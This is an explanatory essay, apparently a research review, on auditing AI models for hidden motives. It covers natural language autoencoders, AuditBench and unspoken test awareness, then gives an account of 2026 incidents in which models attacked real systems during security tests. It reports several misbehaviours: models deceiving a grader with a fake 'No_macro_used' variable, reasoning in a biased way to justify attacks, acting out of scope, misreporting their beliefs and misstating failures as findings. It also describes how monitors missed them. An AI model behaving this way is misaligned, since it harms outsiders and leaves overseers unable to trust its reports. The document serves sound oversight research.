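Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for the finished NLAs. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing h̄, not that 70% of the description is true.

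The two copies could develop a private code that only looks like English. To test this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical, and auditors have to choose which positions to describe.

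### Audits without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the chocolate model to an automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor could talk to the model and, in different versions of the experiment, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. The researchers trained the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text without the Oxford documents. But they built the NLA from copies of the chocolate model, so its weights already contained some information from those documents.

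Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that labelled the addition as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model began its answer.

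Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of a reward-model bias. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found. They mainly helped auditors connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it. Overseers would need this kind of help to predict other behaviour.

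The result depended on which layer the NLA read. Just before the middle of the network, its descriptions mentioned reward models. Two-thirds of the way through, they mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The researchers knew which layer to choose because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the relevant feature there. Auditors looking for an unknown motive would not have an earlier finding like that to guide them.

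Searching the training data could still work better. Auditors that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so an NLA didn't help them further. Auditors that could search all the data did worse, because they expected to find the cause in the later stages and spent most of their time searching those. An NLA helped these auditors.

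An audit that succeeds 15% of the time provides little reassurance when it finds nothing. If 5% of agents have a harmful motive, as in the earlier example, a clean result only lowers the chance that the audited agent has one to about 4.3%.

If repeated audits were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time. But the developers would still have to recognise the right report among ten, most of them wrong or inconclusive.

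### Unspoken awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In each transcript, they used it to describe the activations at 50 random positions in the model's responses. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any description indicated that the model suspected a test. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work at Anthropic met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated this 4% rate as a rough noise floor.

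The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and less than 1% in conversations with claude.ai users.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers made changes that should make recognition more or less likely. When they steered the model towards or away from its representation of being tested, the rate rose or fell as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

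These rates are better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how often the model recognises a test. The method counts a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so a single false alarm is enough. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. It also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model wrote down its suspicions more often than the NLA revealed them, probably because the random positions seldom fell in the relevant passage. Even the descriptions of activations right next to such passages did not mention a test.

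An NLA also suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had reasoned about a grader without writing down that reasoning. A training task prohibited macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but the model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. If these descriptions are right, they reveal a motive that matters far beyond this script, but claims about why a model did something are the hardest kind to check.

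### False claims

Claims about the text that a model has read are easier to check, and many of them are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each one, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description of the model's activation gave other names, including Kristopher Ellis.

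Some claims with no support in the text so far may still be true of the model, such as a claim about what it is planning to write. The descriptions also contain a lot of real information. Another model that read only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose when they trained NLAs on three open models. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check what they find with other methods.

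Developers can reduce the errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the verbalizer read many layers at once and, briefly at the end of training, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Long training could also make an NLA worse at some of their tests even as its reconstructions improved, probably because the information auditors want is not always what helps reconstruction most.

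### Identifying a state and explaining it

An NLA could describe the text perfectly and still be wrong about the model. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an internal state and explaining what it does. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. Training measures only the distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ, so the second claim could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

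*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar weakness in one released NLA. The experiment used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by one false claim, the NLA's description scored higher just 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing given a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The false claims were about the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's purposes, which may be even harder to judge.

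Steering provides the best evidence that the descriptions capture causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. In the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. The edit changed the model's rhyme as intended about half the time. But it may simply have made the model more likely to write words that appeared in the edited description.

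Another experiment avoids that problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty, then used the edited descriptions to steer the model at a single position in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the publicly available version of the model.

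Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the model's choice, but argue that the state need not be a belief about reward. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer. They add that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised.

The first of these objections matters less for finding motives. Overseers want to know which conditions an agent's decisions depend on, and they can learn that without settling whether the agent has beliefs. The second is more serious, because the experiment may have given the model a new reason instead of revealing the one it already had. A better test would remove the information about reward without adding a penalty, and check whether the model returned to odd numbers.

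Šekrst and Geld's argument is also a problem for the results on test awareness. A state that represents artificial-looking prompts could respond to the researchers' changes in the same way as a state that represents being tested. The changes show that the NLA picks up a real difference, but not that it describes the difference correctly.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models instead of one. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or opposing the regulation of AI, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They taught each behaviour either through documents that described it or through conversations that demonstrated it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

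The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of an investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing texts that a helper model starts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
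| Continuing answers that a helper model starts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a helper model to produce many varied prompts, and none of them looked inside the network. Tools that did look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but they made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

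Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The best tool did especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding over 80% of the time. It works by having a model continue a piece of text, which is close to how those models learned their behaviour. As in the original audit of the chocolate model, the most successful method may have worked largely because of traces of the training data.

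Auditors sometimes had the evidence but missed its meaning. One model wrote programs that gave the expected answers to specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that raised the discovery rate to between 83% and 91% on models that had learned from documents. The original tool had reached only 35% to 39% on the same models. The poor result in the table was therefore partly due to the original tool rather than to steering in general.

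Some audits may fail because the behaviour was poorly planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. There may be little for an auditor to find in the other six. The paper's new auditing method succeeded on all seven models that passed the screening.

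An auditor also needs to recognise when a model has no planted behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with none. Under two of the prompts tested, it correctly concluded this only 49% and 53% of the time. Most of its false findings were vague, harmless-sounding goals that could apply to almost any model. AuditBench does not measure this problem, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and it does not penalise wrong guesses.

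Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*: three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and two that were harmless. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

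### Whether planted motives resemble natural ones

Most behaviours in AuditBench are habits, and an auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters people has not explained why. The chocolate model is closer to what worries overseers, because one motive produces dozens of habits. But in both cases, researchers taught the flaw with a lot of data about one subject. A motive that arises by accident might instead develop gradually from many kinds of tasks.

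In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with four interpretability methods. The results varied widely with the training method, and no training method consistently produced the quirks that were easiest to detect.

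The most realistic version mixed the quirk into the data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made the quirk harder to detect. Detection was usually much harder still when the researchers trained a new model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. These methods may therefore be worse at finding an accidental motive than their success on ordinary model organisms suggests.

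Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some model organisms had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation or explain their answers. Across 19 models with planted quirks, a simple method of reading words from activations worked better on the models that had kept more of their general knowledge. So a tool that fails to find a flaw in a damaged model may do better on an undamaged one.

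Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models rather than models with planted flaws, and changed the prompt to find its causes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

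They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. It did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

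Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier to spot because they appear in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of recipes. The causes of the natural behaviours they studied were already in the prompt, so nothing stood out. Success with planted flaws is therefore weak evidence about natural behaviour in general, although the tools might still detect a natural hidden motive if it also looked out of place, as the references to a grader did in Claude Mythos Preview.

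NLAs have helped explain at least one flaw that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some of the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and later found such data. However, Karvonen and colleagues examined this and three other published cases and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour, without seeing any activations.

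## What an investigation of real misconduct established about motives

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Nobody had planted this harmful behaviour. The company had the models' weights, their training data and full transcripts of what they did and wrote, about as much access as any investigator could hope for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes what it learned about why the models did it.

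The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, then used credentials leaked by a system that installed it to enter a security company's database. An internal research model of similar ability broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, assuming it was allowed to. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and has studied that incident in less depth.

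### The account Anthropic withdrew

When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, explaining that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that the company wrote to Congress blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, and that it later walked this back.

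The first account relied on the chain of thought, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

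The correction matters because we learn little about how a model would treat real people from an attack it makes while sincerely believing that nothing around it is real. We learn much more if the model would have attacked even if it had believed its surroundings were real.

### How the investigators worked

The investigators read the chains of thought and interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the models what they thought they were doing. They also used natural language autoencoders and another interpretability tool to look for differences between a model's words and its internal state. They then edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point to see whether the models acted differently. This last method is the same kind of test as moving the coin in CoinRun, and it gives the most direct evidence about motives.

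All of these methods have weaknesses. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. A rerun starts from a transcript that may already contain harmful actions, so the model may simply continue in the same way. The investigators relied on language models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. They are more confident in differences between two versions of an experiment than in any single percentage.

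Anthropic says it trusts the chains of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This choice is debatable, since the chains of thought misled the company in July.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the investigators showed each result of its actions to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning at the time, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion about only three results (1%). It attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

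Not all of this gap is bias, because nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation, so they had less reason to expect one. Suppose Mythos 5 reasonably began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet. After one result, the odds would still be 50 to 1, and the model would be right to keep its view. After seven independent results, they would be 100 to 128, slightly in favour of the real internet. After nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 could have justified its view only by supposing that someone had built a nearly perfect copy of the internet, and it never systematically tested that idea.

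Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers to questions that its actions might affect real systems. This fell to about 15% within the next 200 actions, and to almost zero by the time it published the package. The evidence had not weakened, so the model seems to have become less willing to recognise a danger once it had started acting on its plan.

The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. These contradictions mean that at least some of its answers did not accurately report what it believed,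 but the investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

### What changed its actions

The reruns showed that Mythos 5's stated doubts had little effect on what it did. Just before it committed to its plan, the investigators added signs that the system it could reach was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without the added signs. Adding signs of reality or of a simulation earlier, when it was only exploring, made no clear difference.

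A line stating unambiguously that the system was on the public internet had a much larger effect. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its decision therefore did depend on whether the target was real, but only when it had no doubt. Asking the model whether it would attack a real company would reveal only how it behaves when it is certain the company is real.

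The model's decisions also depended on how recently it had received an instruction. The investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this was the last thing it read before acting, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already been doing the same thing, and found a similar pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. An overseer who sees a model obey an instruction at once in a test therefore learns little about what it will do an hour later.

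### A second incident with the same model

In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people unconnected to the test. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

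*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation of this incident for AISI. During long tasks, a model replaces its older work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it attacked in every rerun. Adding a section explicitly telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 reruns.

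This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the model, possibly because Anthropic put its warning in the latest output the model had read, whereas AISI put the information in a summary of earlier work. If a warning's influence fades as the model continues, AISI's would be weaker. The two teams also studied different tasks, so other differences may be responsible.

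Järviniemi and colleagues also found that every argument by the model that they classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use. An agent that was merely confused should sometimes have made mistakes that favoured the opposite conclusion.

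Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but other models also attacked. When Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In AISI's experiments, however, six of seven models, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people.

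### What the internal readings added

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The model called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder described the environment as real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation.

The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in text where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

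Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. Natural language autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and a score for a single word is hard to interpret. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since a description that called a payment page real might have meant that it belonged to an actual company or only that it had loaded properly. Counting the same signal in exercises that really were simulated would help settle this. If it appeared at 19% of actions there too, the 44 cases would not be evidence of hidden doubt.

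The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it told them its actions were harmless. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers. One description was that the model was "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for why it could continue, so the description may only have summarised the text. This is Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining it.

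### A model that checked and still got it wrong

The internal research model behaved more carefully. Its assigned target shut down partway through the task, and the model reached the real internet while looking for it. The model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real, decided that it was in a complete replica of the internet, and then attacked a system that it took to be part of the exercise.

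Its reading of the evidence was biased too, though less than Mythos 5's. Fresh copies judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to the real internet, while the model itself had judged 31% that way. When the investigators reran the period, it reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias. It conceded at least some every time the investigators asked, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind and concluded that its environment was real.

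The model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which weakens the original stop as evidence that it cared about not harming outsiders. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If the same reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

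The model always stopped when the investigators began its next thought with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting a thought may itself have had some effect.

The most informative change the investigators made was to tell the model that it could stop without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model wanted to complete the exercise no matter what. It seems to have kept going partly because it had no accepted way to stop. Similarly, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

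The interpretability evidence was again weak. In 210 answers, the research model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task anyway. Ten of these contained a stable signal of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that its target was real and stopped. But that comparison may have included only the 15 remaining answers to the same question. If so, there was a 48% chance of finding no signal in them even if it were equally common in both groups.

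### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It began by measuring biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, with a model scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

However, most of the older models did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure, averaging about 4.5 to 5.9. One of them, Opus 4.6, took a severely harmful action in only 21% of runs in a simulated version of the exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Biased reasoning, at least as Anthropic measured it, therefore cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly.

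The investigators then searched the reinforcement learning records and found mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end. The most common kind was an argument that the tests would not check whether the model had followed a rule. Since the rate did not rise, training does not seem to have consistently rewarded this reasoning, but it is unclear how closely the mild form is related to the incident.

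In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its environment was simulated. These were mostly tasks on mock websites where a fault had made the intended solution unavailable, so the model was right about the simulation. Anthropic suggests that training in many simulated environments may have made its models inclined to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. As with the CoinRun agent, training can reward different motives equally. If every website in training is fake, a model that would take care on a real one can earn the same reward as one that never considers the difference.

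The clearest evidence came from changing the training. Anthropic had prepared tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded a model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

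Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it started from a checkpoint from the middle of training, whose biased reasoning score averaged about 5.2. Further training with a wider range of alignment tasks reduced the average to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This shows that developers can reduce biased reasoning without knowing where it came from, but not that leaving out the original tasks caused the incident.

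### Audits and monitors

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this seriously. Anthropic had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such exercises to its tests.

It also ran several existing monitors on the three main transcripts to see what they would have done:

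| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each action before it runs | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% of actions | Denied 55% of actions |
| Later review of reasoning and actions | Flagged about 1% of actions | Would have caught it | Flagged about 50% of actions in the attack |

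The classifiers in the first row reacted to the instructions for the exercise before the models had done anything wrong, because the exercise itself involved hacking. They could have ended the sessions, but they could not have distinguished an authorised test from an attack on outsiders. New monitors designed to stop models from leaving their test environments also caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them only recently.

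The later review would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's chain of thought led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When investigators showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions. The research model's reasoning, by contrast, revealed the misconduct. Its actions looked much like an ordinary exercise, so the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

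### Independent findings and later models

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has called for investigations of such incidents to examine which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents, with access to further transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no findings from this investigation, though the list does not cover everything METR has published. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's August risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

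Later models did better but were still not reliable. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs of the simulated exercise, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic says that its system card (safety report) for Mythos 5.1 still records some biased reasoning, though at a much lower rate than in older models. The card for Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews, has a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful content on public software sites.

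### What each position can take from the case

Changes aimed at the models' reasons worked well, which is some evidence for replacing plan evaluation. Permission to quit stopped the research model every time, whereas the check on each action would have denied only 7% of its actions. But replacement requires developers to know an agent's motives before they trust it. In this case, a developer with every advantage needed about six weeks after its first report to replace a wrong account of the motives with an incomplete one. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They learned mostly by rerunning the model at decisions they already knew were bad, and much less by reading its network.

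Supporters of plan evaluation can reply that nobody needed a theory of Mythos 5's beliefs to see that it should not publish malicious software. The choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 also supports Shah's argument that developers cannot give a model good motives unless they can accurately judge what it does. But the case is a reason for caution when evaluators judge an agent's reasons from its own account of them, and the research model is an example of how a harmful action can look ordinary to a reviewer who sees only the action.

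The results from the monitors are the strongest support for combining methods. The check on each action would have stopped Mythos 5, whose actions the later review would have missed. The later review would have caught the research model, which mostly got past the check. But the same false statements about a simulation misled both the later review and Anthropic's own investigators in July, so another safeguard that relied on the agent's reasoning would have helped little. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, a precaution that works whatever the agent's motives are.

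## Whether good motives are enough for good plans

Even if developers knew that an agent's motives were good, its plans would still depend on its beliefs and skill. Suppose the agent that manages a lake cares about clearing the algae without harming the fish. It could still kill the fish because it wrongly believes that its microbe dies in cold water, or because it miscalculates the dose. It might sacrifice some fish to give nearby farms the clean water they need. A supplier might sell it a microbe with forged test results. Its release might also be harmless alone but damage a river when combined with releases in twenty other lakes that drain into it.

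### An agent that thought it had permission

Among the incidents that Anthropic investigated, those involving Claude Opus 4.7 show how hard it can be to tell a false belief from a bad motive. In the exercise, the model had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against its assigned target, it looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The model made the same mistake about the same company in four runs.

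Unlike Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. When Anthropic interrupted copies of the transcript to ask, the model said so 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. It reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the names matched. The investigators then added information to the transcript and reran the model:

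| Added information | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

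More evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behaviour, since the model already believed this. Evidence that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour a lot, so its decisions depended partly on whether it thought it had permission. On this reading, the model had an acceptable motive but falsely believed it had permission, and correcting that belief mostly corrected its behaviour.

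But this doesn't explain why the model never checked. Its reasoning raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the investigators asked it to divide its confidence between three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that this was a real company with no connection to the exercise. If a check would settle the matter, it is worth making whenever

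0.25 × harm of attacking an outsider > cost of checking

Skipping the check would therefore make sense only if the agent considered the attack less than four times as bad as the inconvenience of a check.

The model may not have considered those odds until someone asked. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The question was leading, but the model evidently had the information it needed to doubt itself.

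If motives determine which problems an agent notices, as Turner argues, then the failure to check is at least partly a fault of motive. The model's concern for permission seems to have influenced it when something else raised the subject, but rarely led it to raise the subject itself. An overseer who had watched it obey every prohibition would have correctly concluded that it respects prohibitions, but would still not have predicted the attack.

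Other models' behaviour also suggests that the belief about whether the systems were real was not decisive. Anthropic gave them the same transcript at the point where Opus 4.7 found the company. Nearly all of them almost always said the systems were real, but Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed 82% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 4.7. The comparison doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 cared more about having permission or was just less ready to assume it did.

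Reading Opus 4.7's beliefs could have revealed its assumption that anything it could reach was a legitimate target. Reviewing the plan would have been simpler, because a reviewer who knew that no real company had agreed to take part could have rejected the attack without knowing the model's motives. Even an automatic check might have been enough. In a small number of reruns with the check that would have denied 55% of its actions, the model generally gave up the attack once the check blocked it, and did not attack anyone else.

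### Good intentions and bad work

An agent can also be right about what it is allowed to do and still do it badly. The research group Epoch AI tests this by giving models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning experiments. In October, six models each received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

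In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. The paper still counts this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An overseer who had confirmed that GPT-6 Astra wanted to do honest research would have had no reason to expect this mistake.

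Newer models were not good enough to work unchecked either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

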